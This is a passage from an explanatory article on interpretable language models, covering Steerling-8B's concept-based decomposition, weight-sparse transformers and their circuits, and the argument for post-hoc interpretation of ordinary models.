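Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applies this idea to text. Guide Labs trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 1.35 trillion tokens, but first had to create the concept library. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for passages from 6.6 million documents, and the team merged these into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training text with these concepts. The library takes the place of a spectral library, but its entries are names and descriptions rather than measurements of pure samples.

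Just before the model chooses a word, it splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual

The known part is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts. The unknown part is a similar sum for concepts that the model learns without labels, and the residual is what remains. The final layer is linear, so the score of each possible word splits exactly into contributions from the three parts, and the contributions from the known and unknown parts split further by concept.

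Even random concepts would give an exact split, because the residual makes up any difference. To counter this risk, the developers randomly drop the residual during training and train the unknown concepts to account for what the known ones miss. In the finished model, the known and unknown concepts together supply 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score.

This percentage includes both known concepts, which have names, and unknown concepts, which don't. If a word's score of 8 consisted of 1 from known concepts, 6 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual, concepts would supply 87.5% of the score, but named concepts would supply only 12.5%. The names are also imperfect. A language model rated how well each concept's label fit the words the concept promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

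The guarantee covers the last step of the computation, so it shows how much each concept added to a word's score, but not why the billions of weights before that step activated the concept. Steerling-8B therefore resembles an unmixing autoencoder with a linear decoder and an opaque encoder. Its developers say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. Users can also steer it by adding a concept's direction to the model's hidden states, but they do this in earlier layers too, where the exact sum no longer predicts the result.

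Steerling-8B also learns to fill in masked tokens. Because the mask already marks missing information during training, the developers can use it as the baseline for integrated gradients.

On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, because the models differ in many other ways. The developers also trained small models with and without the concept module on the same data, and concluded that the module reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale.

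The evidence for this is promising but limited. It comes from four levels of computing power, and in the smallest models the concept module was larger than the rest of the network. Steerling-8B's error in predicting text was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models. Three of the four interpretability measures were close to their predicted values, the fourth was better than predicted, and all four improved with scale.

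### Cutting most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers, the type of network behind most language models, without concept labels. After each training step, they set nearly all the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each table. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit connects to only a few others.

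The researchers trained these models on Python code and studied 20 simple tasks. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connected units) that could still do the task. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. In an early layer, one unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model can still do the task when the researchers freeze everything outside the circuit, but does badly when they freeze the circuit instead.

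Another circuit gives better evidence of understanding, because it let the researchers predict a mistake. The model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging the number of open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one open bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the model failed as expected, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

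In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights rather than chosen tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing when the weight matters. A rule passed only if it held up on ten new samples of text. About 15% of the non-zero weights passed in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no simple description, even though their connections are easy to list.

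Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. They have not managed to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Others have trained larger models with less strict sparsity. For example, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a network of about 416 million parameters, up to 90% of them zero, that predicts steps in mathematical proofs.

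Removing weights from an existing model would take less compute, but it may not make the model simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed up to 90% of the weights of networks that classify images. The circuits for individual classes did not shrink, and most were slightly larger than in the original network.

### The case for studying ordinary models

The most capable models are not built to be readable, and companies have practical reasons to keep using them. Madsen and colleagues note that insurers and lenders mostly lack the expertise to design interpretable networks. They can choose a basic model such as a decision tree, which is often less accurate, or buy a strong general-purpose model and explain it afterwards. Researchers who design readable models are also always trying to match more capable ones, because most of the field works only on performance.

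Post-hoc study also needs far fewer resources. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, using 500 million tokens. Steerling-8B's developers needed 2,700 times as many tokens and had to label the training text first. Other researchers have already applied sparse autoencoders to large commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

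An imperfect explanation can be enough when someone can check it. Madsen and colleagues suggest using post-hoc methods in drug discovery, where researchers can take a hypothesis from an explanation and test it in the laboratory. They also describe a hospital that needed people to enter patient data and accepted only applicants with programming experience. A standard fairness test would not check for such a rule, but an explanation that highlighted "programming" in a few applications could lead an investigator to suspect it. The investigator could then delete the word and see whether the decision changed.

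This argument is weaker when nobody can run the check, or when a mistake would do harm before anyone noticed. Madsen and colleagues accept that intrinsic models are preferable for critical applications. Steerling-8B, though only partly readable, also weakens the claim that readable models cannot compete, at least among models of its size.

As a compromise, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their hidden states. In one test, they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and used the bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second test, on predicting a colon at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary, but suggest that the method could one day explain a narrow, important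 behaviour of a large model, such as deception, without explaining everything else.

Without such a link, a readable replacement explains only its own behavior. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use far fewer attention connections, then compared the components that mattered most on two tasks before and after retraining. Only 40% to 50% were the same. The paper treats the difference as an expected result of simplifying the model. But the simpler version could mislead someone who wanted to know why the original GPT-2 gave a particular answer.
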